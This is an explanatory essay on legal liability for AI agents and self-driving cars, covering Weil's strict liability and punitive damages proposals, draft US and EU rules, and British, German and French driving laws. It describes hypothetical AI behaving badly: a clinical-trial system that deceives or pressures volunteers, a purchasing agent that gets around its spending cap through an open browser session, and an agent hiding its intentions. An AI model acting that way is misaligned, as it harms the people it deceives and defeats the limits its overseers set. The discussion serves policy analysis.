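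In Congress, objections to strict liability usually concern competition with China. At the September 2026 hearing where law professor Paul Ohm urged strict liability for developers, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with Chinese AI, according to Roll Call. Foreign developers whose agents injure Americans could face the same claims, so the rule needn't favor them in the American market. But collecting damages from a company with no American assets is much harder, and liability wouldn't slow Chinese companies' work in China.

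### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for several years that liability should be central to AI policy. Weil (2026) applies this argument to agents in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*. His proposal includes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity.

In his view, negligence is too narrow a test. A court can decide whether a developer should have added a known safeguard, but the more important decision may be whether to release a system that nobody knows how to make safe. Judges and juries are badly placed to review that decision. Strict liability leaves the decision to the developer, which knows most about the system, and makes the developer pay if it decides badly.

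Even strict liability fails for the largest harms. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that the current American system can't handle catastrophic AI risk because most of the expected harm comes from disasters too large to compensate. He calls such risks uninsurable. Nobody could enforce a damages award, because the company couldn't pay it or the courts no longer worked. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he explains that once the possible loss exceeds what a company could ever pay, any further increase in the loss doesn't affect the company's finances.

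Suppose a new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a developer with $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and it would refuse to spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the danger.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging the developer earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, normally to punish and deter outrageous conduct. He would add them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for but that could easily have been much worse. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* states that the aim is for those who create and deploy AI to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

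If the model above also has a 10 percent chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $10 billion per near miss would bring the developer's expected cost to about $1 billion. The developer would then have a financial reason to spend the $50 million.

In one of Weil's examples, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Their injuries are small enough to compensate. But the system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with the same tendency might do far more damage.

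A jury could treat an agent's breach of a declared limit as evidence of a near miss. If the purchasing agent confuses two product names, the mistake has little to do with catastrophe, and the developer should owe ordinary compensation. If it gets around its spending cap through an open browser session, the loss is no greater, but the behavior is more alarming because it suggests that the developer can't reliably confine its agents.

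### What the proposal needs to work

This works only if near misses are common enough for the developer to be able to pay the award. If their probability in the example were 0.1 percent instead of 10 percent, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer couldn't pay either. Weil accepts this limit in a blog post for the Institute for Law & AI, writing that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give any warning. An agent that could hide its intentions until it was too late to stop it would be such a risk.

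The precautions that prevent near misses must also help prevent catastrophes. Otherwise, companies could train away the small, embarrassing incidents and leave the large danger in place. Weil concedes this problem in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and says the damages formula should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. This principle is right, but applying it requires knowing what causes catastrophic behavior, which is among the least settled questions in AI safety.

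Someone has to estimate the danger, and Weil thinks jurors could do this by relying on expert witnesses and choosing a figure within the range that a reasonable person should have reached. But experts disagree enormously about catastrophic risk from AI, so one jury might award $100 million and another $10 billion for the same incident. A developer can still respond to the average award, but insurers would find such awards very hard to price.

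American law would have to change too. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil wants to allow them without either. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. For the burned guest, nine times the compensation is about $1.35 million. The Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil has some support in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm. But TXO had acted in bad faith. A state legislature also can't override the constitutional limits.

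Finally, strict liability compensates victims only if developers can pay. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance raises the amount a victim can collect and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's safety work. But Douglas reports in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* that rogue agents are a new risk for insurers, who find it hard to determine what was foreseeable and what caused the harm. Strict liability would simplify their task a little by making foreseeability less important. If no insurer offered the required coverage, however, the requirement would work as a ban.

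Large awards under Weil's approach could make even small incidents "existentially costly for major AI companies", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. Companies would then have a strong reason to hide near misses or settle quickly with victims, and regulators and other developers would learn less from these incidents. The proposal would work better alongside a duty to report incidents, with serious penalties for concealment.

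A developer also can't be held liable for every effect of its release. Weil notes that a company that advances the state of the art may lead its rivals to move faster and take less care, but that holding it liable for their actions would be neither fair nor practical.

### Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would help third parties sue AI developers when their agents cause harm, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its purpose similarly. Developers could owe damages even if they had taken reasonable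 care.

The guest is the kind of claimant Trahan has in mind. She had no dealings with the developer, and the hardest part of her case is proving what went wrong inside that company. The draft's focus on third parties makes sense because a hotel that buys an agent can negotiate price and warranties, while the guest can't.

The act's effect would depend on the defenses in its final text. If a developer could avoid liability by showing that its customer had ignored a declared limit, the guest would lose her claim because the hotel had switched off reviews, which she could neither know about nor prevent. If the developer had no such defense, it would pay her and then seek a contribution from the hotel. The act's definition of a developer also matters, because one company often builds the model and another builds the agent.

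Strict liability would affect small developers most. In the running example, it costs any developer an average of $60 per customer a year, so a start-up with 50 customers would owe $3,000 in an average year. But a single burn would cost it $150,000, which a large company could easily pay. The usual solution is insurance, provided that insurers will cover a young company with no accident record. Exempting small developers seems worse, because a large developer could then avoid liability by putting its riskiest agent in a small subsidiary with few assets.

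### Strict liability only for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers states a model bill that applies strict liability to a much smaller set of cases. The developer of a frontier model would be liable without proof of negligence or a defect, but only if the model caused one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

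- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

The bill treats frontier AI development as an ultra-hazardous activity once such harm occurs. Like the institute's product liability bill, it covers only general-purpose models above a computing threshold and bars the defense that a model acted on its own. Victims could sue individually or as a class, state attorneys general could seek civil penalties, and developers couldn't force victims into arbitration.

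The strict liability bill exempts deployers and users, and a contract can't make them reimburse the developer. The bill leaves negligence law in place, so a careless hotel can still face a negligence claim. Under the Future of Life Institute's companion bill on product liability, by contrast, deployers can share liability according to their contribution to the harm.

The burned guest would get nothing under this bill. The 12-month rule could still cover ordinary products if courts add up unrelated injuries. At one serious burn per million unreviewed orders, agents built on the same model would cause 500 injuries over 500 million orders. A developer might then owe nothing until the 500th burn, which would make it strictly liable for all 500.

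The bill imposes liability later than Weil's proposal would. An incident that injures ten people triggers no liability under the bill, even though it might reveal the same flaw that later kills thousands. The largest disasters would bankrupt the developer. The bill should work best for harm between these extremes, such as a $2 billion failure that a large developer could pay for. Compulsory insurance would extend that range, but the institute's summary doesn't mention it.

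Under a special provision for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a developer that releases a model's weights is strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version. Critics of such rules object that the developer can't monitor these users, recall the model or charge them for the risk. A supporter would answer that this lack of control makes releasing the weights more dangerous, and that the people who later use or modify the model are unlikely to have enough money to pay for the harm. Both points are true. The rule would probably discourage open releases of the most capable models, but it wouldn't affect smaller ones, which would fall below the computing threshold. Limiting liability to foreseeable harm softens the rule, but also lets the developer argue about what it should have known, much as in a negligence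 case.

### Europe considered making operators pay

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Parliament's draft regulation distinguished two kinds of operator. A "frontend" operator controls a risk connected with running the system and benefits from running it, so the hotel would be one. A "backend" operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, so a developer that updates the agent and runs its servers would be one. If the backend operator was also the producer, however, the draft applied product liability law to it instead.

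Under the draft, operators of high-risk systems couldn't escape liability by proving that they had been careful or by blaming the system's autonomy. The only excuse was force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The draft limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, and required operators to insure. The caps made insurance easier to price but left groups of badly injured victims undercompensated. For other systems, which would probably include a purchasing agent, operators could avoid liability by proving that they weren't at fault.

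The Commission chose a milder approach in its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, which kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission planned to reconsider strict liability for operators five years after the directive took effect.

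In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU's new product liability directive covers developers whose agents are defective, but no EU-wide rule makes the business running an agent strictly liable. The guest's claim against the hotel therefore depends on national law.

French law suggests one way to divide such a claim. France makes the keeper of a thing liable for the harm it causes, and since a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, its courts have sometimes separated control of a thing's internal structure from control of its use. If courts applied this distinction to the purchasing agent, the developer would pay when the agent confused two products, and the hotel would pay when the burn resulted from switching off reviews. But lawyers still dispute whether software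 counts as a thing under this rule.

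## How do automated-driving laws divide liability?

Great Britain, Germany, France and several American states have rewritten their traffic laws for self-driving cars. These laws are the closest thing yet to liability based on declared limits, because many of their rules depend on whether the system was driving under its permitted conditions. They partly shift criminal liability from drivers to manufacturers. Compensation still comes mainly from motor insurance, and a manufacturer usually pays only if the insurer can prove a case against it.

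### Great Britain's self-driving test

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorize a vehicle that passes a self-driving test. To pass, the vehicle must have a feature that can drive it "safely and legally" while nobody controls it or watches the road in order to step in immediately. A Level 2 system fails however well it drives, because it needs a driver to watch the road. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government must set out the details in a statement of safety principles, with the aim that authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

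Each authorization specifies the locations and circumstances it covers, because a car might pass the test on motorways but fail it in towns. It also specifies how the user switches the feature on and off. These conditions work like an operational design domain, except that the government sets the official version. Investigators therefore wouldn't have to decide whether a help page or an advertisement defines the limits, as they might with an AI agent. The draft safety principles also include an expectation that vehicles operate only within their authorized domain, according to Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.

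Every authorized vehicle must have an authorized self-driving entity, which will probably be the manufacturer or the software company. This company is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle still passes the test, and it must be of good repute and good financial standing. If a vehicle can travel with nobody on board who could take over, as a robotaxi can, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems.

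### Immunity for the user-in-charge

The 2024 Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge" while an authorized feature is driving. Under section 47, the user-in-charge doesn't commit an offense that arises from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light. This protection can continue after the person takes back control. For example, if the system steers into an unavoidable collision and hands over control a moment before impact, the person is still immune as long as they then drive as a careful and competent driver would.

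The immunity doesn't cover most of the user-in-charge's other duties. Apart from this immunity, the law treats them as the driver, so a user-in-charge who is drunk or has no license still commits an offense. They also remain responsible for unpaid tolls, for where they leave the car, and for setting off in a car that is obviously dangerous.

A takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand", gives the user a fixed period to resume control. The government must set requirements so that, as far as reasonably practicable:

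- anyone who might legally be the user can perceive the request, including people with disabilities;
- the period is long enough for them to prepare and take over;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- a further signal marks the end of the period;
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The user's immunity ends when the period does, with one exception. If the user doesn't respond and the car fails to handle that safely, in breach of its authorization requirements, the user remains immune from any resulting offense. A user who relies on this exception only has to produce enough evidence to raise the point, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. By contrast, the user normally has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period hadn't ended. The scheme depends on people being able to notice a request and respond in time, which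 is far from certain.

Under section 48, a user whose car drives itself outside the authorized conditions loses immunity only if they got the feature to work there by deliberately interfering with the car's equipment, or knew that someone else had done so. If the software switches itself on, or stays on, where it shouldn't, the user is still immune. The Act therefore treats a system that leaves its limits by itself much like one that stays inside them. A user also keeps the immunity if they couldn't reasonably have known that the government had suspended the car's authorization.

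### Does the company commit the driver's offense?

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company does not commit careless driving or speeding when its car drives badly, even where the user is immune. Many people assume that it does, and loose summaries can give that impression. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, for example, describes the company, or "self-driving entity", as "responsible for the way the vehicle drives".

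What happens instead is that the *vehicle* commits a "traffic infraction". Section 44 defines this as anything the vehicle does that would be an offense, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control. Nobody has to ask what the software intended, because the definition assumes that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind. An infraction isn't a conviction of anyone. It allows the transport secretary to impose regulatory sanctions on the self-driving entity:

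| Sanction | Effect |
|---|---|
| Compliance notice | The company must take steps to make similar infractions less likely |
| Redress notice | The company must put right or compensate for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users |
| Monetary penalty | The company pays a sum up to a maximum that regulations must set and may base on turnover |
| Change to the authorization | The government varies, suspends or withdraws permission for the vehicle to drive itself |

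The last of these could easily be the most expensive. An authorization can cover every vehicle of a type, and a single infraction is a legal ground for suspending it without the company's agreement, although the company can appeal. A manufacturer could probably absorb a fine for one collision more easily than a suspension that required every customer to go back to driving manually.

The company faces civil sanctions for how its cars drive, but it can also commit crimes, particularly by misleading the regulator. Section 24 makes it an offense to give the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to withhold such information when required to provide it. The company has a defense if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The maximum sentence is 14 years in prison if the true information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular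 kind of dangerous incident and someone then dies or is seriously injured in such an incident. A senior manager who consented to the Section 24 offense also commits it.

### Limits on marketing

Two further offenses apply to companies whose advertising overstates what their cars can do. Section 78 reserves certain words for vehicles that can drive themselves. It had no effect at first because the government hadn't specified any words, as Morgan Lewis' *New restrictions on advertising self-driving vehicles in the UK* (2026) explains. In July 2026 the government chose eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "drive itself". The restrictions start on January 7, 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Sellers can still call a feature "autonomous emergency braking", as long as they don't suggest that the whole car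 drives itself.

Section 79 is broader and covers any business communication likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorized vehicle can safely and legally drive itself, even if it uses none of the eight terms. Both offenses carry up to two years in prison. These rules address discrepancies between manuals and marketing before anyone is hurt, whereas the juries in *Leichtamer* and *Denny* considered the advertisements only after an injury.

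### The insurer pays first

In Britain, victims claim compensation under a separate, older statute, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the resulting death, injury or property damage. The victim doesn't have to prove that the driver was careless or that the software was defective, but she does have to show that the vehicle at least partly caused the accident. That could be difficult if, say, she ran into the back of it after it had braked normally.

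The person in the driver's seat can also claim, whereas a driver injured in a crash with no one else at fault would ordinarily have nobody to sue. Drivers can't claim if their negligence in letting the car start driving itself was the sole cause of the accident. Otherwise, a victim's own carelessness reduces the award in the usual way. The insurer isn't liable for damage to the automated vehicle itself, and its liability for property damage is capped.

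An insurer can limit what it pays an insured person who made prohibited software changes or failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. But it can't apply these limits to a stranger whom the car injures. It must pay the stranger, and can then try to recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows.

After settling the claim, the insurer can pursue anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, including the manufacturer. Section 5 gives it no better a claim than the victim would have had, so it must prove negligence, or a defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The main benefit is that the insurer, which has lawyers and engineers, fights that case, and the victim doesn't have to wait for the result. For small claims, however, proving a software defect could cost more than the insurer would recover. Manufacturers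 would then avoid many of the costs of minor crashes, and drivers would pay them through their premiums.

### Germany starts with the keeper

Germany already had a rule to make sure victims were paid. Under section 7 of its Road Traffic Act, a car's keeper is strictly liable for injuries and damage the car causes in operation. The keeper is the person who has control of the car and bears its running costs, usually the owner. The only general excuse is force majeure, which doesn't include a software failure. The keeper must carry liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

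Section 18 also makes the driver liable unless they prove they weren't at fault. The driver and keeper normally share one insurance policy, so this presumption of fault often makes little difference to the victim. But a driver injured by their own car's system can't use the keeper's strict liability and may have to sue the manufacturer. The British scheme is more generous in this respect.

In 2017 Germany legalized systems that drive while a person remains available to take over. The law did not change the basic liability rules, so the driver and the keeper can both still be liable in automated mode, according to *The new German bill on automated vehicles*. The reform doubled the caps on strict liability for such vehicles, to €10 million for death or injury in one accident and €2 million for property damage.

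The new section 1a allows a person to use an automated system only as intended, and the manufacturer's system description largely determines the intended use. If the description limits the system to motorways, using it on a country road is unlawful. The manufacturer must also declare that the car meets a list of technical requirements. According to Ashurst, these include complying with traffic rules, warning the driver in time to take over, and letting the driver switch the system off at any time.

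This is closer than the British scheme to basing liability on limits that a company declares for itself. Pinsent Masons reported concerns that manufacturers could fill the description with disclaimers to reduce their liability. But Gleiss Lutz's *New legal rules automated driving* notes that the car must also alert the driver to any use that conflicts with the description. A manufacturer that excludes driving in fog therefore needs a car that can recognize fog. If the car can't, it may not strictly qualify as an automated vehicle, and its driver wouldn't be allowed to use the system. The alert requirement therefore restrains disclaimers, but only for conditions that a machine can detect.

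### When a German driver must resume control

The person who switches the system on is still legally the driver, even while doing something else. Gen Re's *Revision of the Road Traffic Act Almost Paves the Way* explains that this driver may turn away from the driving. Section 1b requires them to stay alert enough to take over without delay when they receive a takeover request, or when they recognize, or obvious circumstances should make them recognize, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

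The second duty exposes German drivers to more liability than British ones. Suppose heavy snow begins to fall and the system, which isn't meant for snow, gives no warning. A British user-in-charge is immune unless they interfered with the equipment. A German driver may be at fault for failing to look up from a film and notice the snow. Lawyers can dispute what is "obvious" to someone whom the law allows to stop watching the road.

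Section 63a requires the car to keep records that help settle such disputes. It must store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The keeper must make these records available to people who need them to pursue a claim over an accident. The normal retention period is six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping, which manufacturers follow in many countries, requires a similar recorder.

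The records can show that the system was driving, or that the driver ignored a takeover request for 12 seconds, but not why the system failed to detect a pedestrian. An insurer that wants to recover its money from the manufacturer would need sensor data and the software, which are much harder to get.

### The technical supervisor

A second German reform, which took effect in July 2021, allows vehicles with no driver. According to the Library of Congress (2021), such a vehicle must be able to drive itself within a defined operating area. Under this reform, state authorities approve the operating area.

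The law replaces the driver with a technical supervisor. Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* explains that this must be a natural person who can intervene in an emergency, though they needn't be in the vehicle. The supervisor can switch the system off and approve maneuvers it proposes when it gets stuck, but doesn't steer and doesn't have to watch the road continuously.

The keeper remains strictly liable and must arrange insurance that also covers the supervisor. But the presumption of fault in section 18 applies only to drivers, so anyone suing a supervisor has to prove negligence. This seems fair, since a supervisor may know only what the vehicle has reported. The manufacturer must assess risks, protect the vehicle's electronics against attack and train the people who will operate it. Breaching these duties could help a claimant show that the manufacturer was negligent.

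### France makes the manufacturer a possible defendant

France went further than Britain or Germany in exposing manufacturers to criminal liability. An ordinance of April 14, 2021 amended the highway code, effective September 2022. A driver isn't criminally responsible for maneuvers an automated system performs while it controls the car within its conditions of use. During those periods, the manufacturer can be criminally liable for unintentionally causing death or injury, but only if prosecutors prove it was at fault.

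The manufacturer can therefore be liable under this rule only if the system was operating within its stated conditions. A prosecutor must prove this, as well as the kind of carelessness that French law requires for such offenses, perhaps in the design or testing. Outside those conditions, a prosecutor would need to rely on general criminal law, which also applies to companies.

The driver must remain able to respond to a takeover request. They regain ordinary criminal responsibility when they resume control or when the transition period ends, whichever comes first. They also regain it if they ignore police instructions or fail to give way to emergency vehicles, even if the system is driving properly.

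The ordinance left compensation to the 1985 Badinter law. Under that law, an injured pedestrian, cyclist or passenger doesn't have to prove fault to recover from the insurer of a vehicle involved in the accident. The insurer can't reduce an injury claim for the victim's ordinary carelessness. The claim fails only if the victim's inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident, and children, older people and severely disabled people have stronger protection. The insurer may then pursue the manufacturer under product liability law.

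### Michigan treats the system as the driver

In the United States, states make most traffic law. Under a 2016 Michigan law, when an automated driving system that can operate without a human is engaged, it counts as the driver for deciding whether the vehicle complied with traffic law. This relieves passengers of the driver's responsibility, but a computer can't pay a fine or compensate anyone, so calling it the driver doesn't by itself settle who is liable.

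Michigan filled part of this gap for the on-demand fleets that vehicle manufacturers run under a special state program. While the system controls a vehicle in such a fleet, the manufacturer must assume liability for every incident in which the system is at fault. This comes close to transferring liability directly to the manufacturer, but it is still subject to Michigan's no-fault insurance system, under which insurers pay most medical costs whoever caused the crash. Another Michigan provision generally protects a manufacturer when somebody else converts its vehicle into an automated one, unless the vehicle was defective from the start.

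### Mercedes and Drive Pilot

A manufacturer can also accept responsibility voluntarily. Mercedes-Benz won German approval in December 2021 for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorways, and began selling it in May 2022. At first it worked only in heavy traffic at up to 60 kilometers an hour, in daylight and reasonable weather. Mercedes later raised the system's top speed to 95 kilometers an hour in Germany, and Nevada and California approved a version in 2023. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request within about ten seconds, the car brakes to a stop with its hazard lights on.

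Mercedes representatives said that the company would take responsibility for crashes that the system caused while it was engaged, provided that the driver had met their own duties. This changed less than press reports often suggested. In Germany the keeper's insurer still has to pay the victim, and Mercedes would already be liable for a defective system under product liability law. Because the promise was a public statement rather than an insurance policy, its value would depend on whether Mercedes paid promptly or disputed that the system was at fault. No reported case seems to have tested this.

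It did show that a manufacturer was willing to say such a thing if the conditions were narrow enough. Those conditions may have been too narrow for customers. After weak demand, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class launched in January 2026 and turned its attention to a Level 2 system that works on many more roads but leaves the driver responsible for the driving.

### One crash under three laws

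Suppose a man borrows his sister's car, which has a system that drives it in motorway traffic jams. He switches the system on in dry daylight and watches a film. A woman is standing in the road beside a broken-down taxi. The car, travelling at 50 kilometers an hour, fails to recognize her, hits her, and breaks her leg. For Britain, assume that the 2024 Act is fully in force and that the government has authorized the car.

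| System driving within its conditions | Great Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the woman first? | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer | The car's insurer |
| Can the man be guilty of a driving offense? | No | Only if he was careless | No |
| What does the manufacturer face? | Regulatory sanctions and a claim from the insurer | A claim from the insurer | Prosecution if it was at fault, and a claim from the insurer |

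In Germany the sister is strictly liable as keeper, even though she was nowhere near the crash. Her brother is presumed to be at fault unless he proves otherwise. The car's records would help him by showing that the system was on and had issued no takeover request, and he had no apparent reason to take over on a dry, sunny motorway. The manufacturer can't be convicted, because German criminal law applies only to individuals, but authorities can impose regulatory fines on companies.

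If the woman was careless to stand in the traffic lane, a British or German court could reduce her compensation, but a French court almost certainly couldn't.

Now suppose heavy rain starts and the system issues a takeover request. The man is wearing headphones and ignores it. When the transition period ends, the car slows down in its lane, as its designers intended, and hits the woman at low speed. An attentive driver would have steered around her.

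| After an ignored takeover request | Great Britain | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the woman first? | The car's insurer | The keeper's insurer | The car's insurer |
| Can the man be guilty of a driving offense? | Yes, unless the car's unsafe reaction caused it | Yes, if he was careless | Yes |
| What does the manufacturer face? | Sanctions if the car broke traffic rules, and a weaker claim from the insurer | A weaker claim from the insurer | A weaker claim from the insurer, and prosecution only if its own fault contributed |

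The British result depends on how well the car performed its emergency stop. If the car should have detected the woman while slowing down, it may have failed to cope safely with an unresponsive user, and the man would then keep his immunity for what followed. If the stop met the requirements, prosecutors could charge him with careless driving. The British insurer would have to pay under the 2018 Act as long as the feature was still engaged, so it matters how each authorization defines when a feature is on. If the feature had switched off, the woman would need to prove the man's negligence, although the same insurer would probably pay.

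The insurer still has a claim against the manufacturer in all three countries, but a weaker one. A manufacturer can foresee that some people will miss a request, and a court could find the system defective if a better one would have changed lanes or braked sooner.

The woman can recover in all six situations without knowing whether the system was inside its conditions or whether anyone had ignored a request. In these countries, the limits mostly affect punishment and the later dispute between the insurer and the manufacturer. Her compensation can be kept separate from those questions because every car must be insured, so similar rules for AI agents would need a substitute for that insurance.

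### How much of this is in operation?

Britain has the most detailed rules but the least experience of using them. The section of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* that requires the government to list self-driving vehicles has been in force since April 2021, but the list was empty when the government published it a year later.

Parliament passed the newer Act in May 2024, and the government is bringing it into force in stages. In June 2026, some provisions in the official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still had no legal effect. The offense of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving software since January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The provisions on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b)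 and (10)) and section 93*. A week later, the government opened applications for a pilot scheme.

The central part of the Act can't work yet because the government may not authorize any vehicle until the safety principles take effect. Until the first authorization, nobody can be a user-in-charge, so the immunity doesn't apply to anyone. Lightwood told Parliament in June that he would present the principles for approval in 2027, and the *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the whole Act that year.

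The German and French laws are in force, but few people have used them. Level 3 cars have been expensive and rare. Driverless passenger services are operating in several American and Chinese cities, but none had launched in Europe by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Germany passed its 2021 law partly to encourage such services. Without them, there has been little chance to see how the law's liability rules work after serious accidents.

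The best-known claims data come from a 2024 US study by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, they found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers over the same distance. The totals were small, at nine property claims and two injury claims, and Waymo was studying its own product. The London Assembly Transport Committee doubted that safety results from American cities would necessarily carry over to London's roads.

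The study measured how often people made claims, not who eventually paid them. Waymo develops the system and runs the taxis, so its record can't show how a manufacturer and a private owner would share a loss. Neither Germany nor France appears to publish figures on how often insurers recover money from manufacturers after an automated-mode crash, or how much insurers spend trying.

Britain may eventually produce better evidence. Once the first authorization takes effect, the government must report every year on how authorized vehicles perform. It must also report within two years on whether the insurance arrangements are working.

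## Can a human supervisor be expected to take over?

Traffic laws return at least some responsibility to the driver after a takeover request. The purchasing agent's review step makes a similar demand on the hotel's staff. Both make sense only if an ordinary person can notice the problem and act in time.

### How quickly do drivers take over?

Researchers usually study takeovers in a driving simulator. The car drives itself until an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers time how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, which reported 520 average takeover times. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the experiment. They took longer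 if they had been looking at something else or holding a device. Age made no consistent difference.

Average response times varied widely. In one experiment, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. In another, which gave them a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarize, found that people typically took about three seconds.

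A slow takeover can still be a good one. Liang (2025) notes in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that drivers given more time to take over generally take longer and perform better. One older review considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered ten seconds adequate. A car at 95 kilometers an hour covers about 185 meters in seven seconds and 264 meters in ten, so the system would have to recognize a hazard from a long way off, which is hard when the hazard is of a kind it recognizes poorly.

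These figures probably overstate how well drivers take over. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the volunteers knew they were in an experiment, and that averages hide the slow drivers who are most likely to crash. Practice also helped the volunteers, but the owner of a reliable car may get their first urgent request to take over after months of uneventful driving.

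Telling people to stay aware of the road may not be enough either. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites several experiments in which drivers who knew more about their surroundings didn't take over any more safely. Mental load and stress seemed to matter more.

The best recent evidence comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a study of 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers on real roads taking over from Level 2 systems, which require the driver to watch the road. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 65.6 percent of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they started before the system disengaged, so they had often noticed something before the handover.

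The danger often kept growing after the handover. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

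Some of this is physics, since a car closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The clips also can't show how often drivers fail to take over, because every clip contains a takeover. Still, a rule that makes the driver fully responsible as soon as the system disengages would often do so when the danger is near its worst.

Taking over is easier when the car alerts the driver. A meta-analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that alerts were associated with takeover times about 65 percent shorter. But a system can't issue an alert about a mistake it hasn't detected.

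### How well do people check an AI agent's work?

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that people using Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 percent of the actions for which it asks permission. Even careful reviewers could approve that many, because most of what a good agent proposes deserves approval. The approval rate doesn't measure how many of the bad actions people stop, which is more important.

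A month earlier, Anthropic had also reported that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to stop checking each step and watch for signs of trouble instead. This may be a sensible way to supervise a programmer's assistant, but it works only if the user can see the trouble.

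*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested human supervision by having 248 people use an AI agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Involving people could help, but participants easily trusted bad plans that looked plausible.

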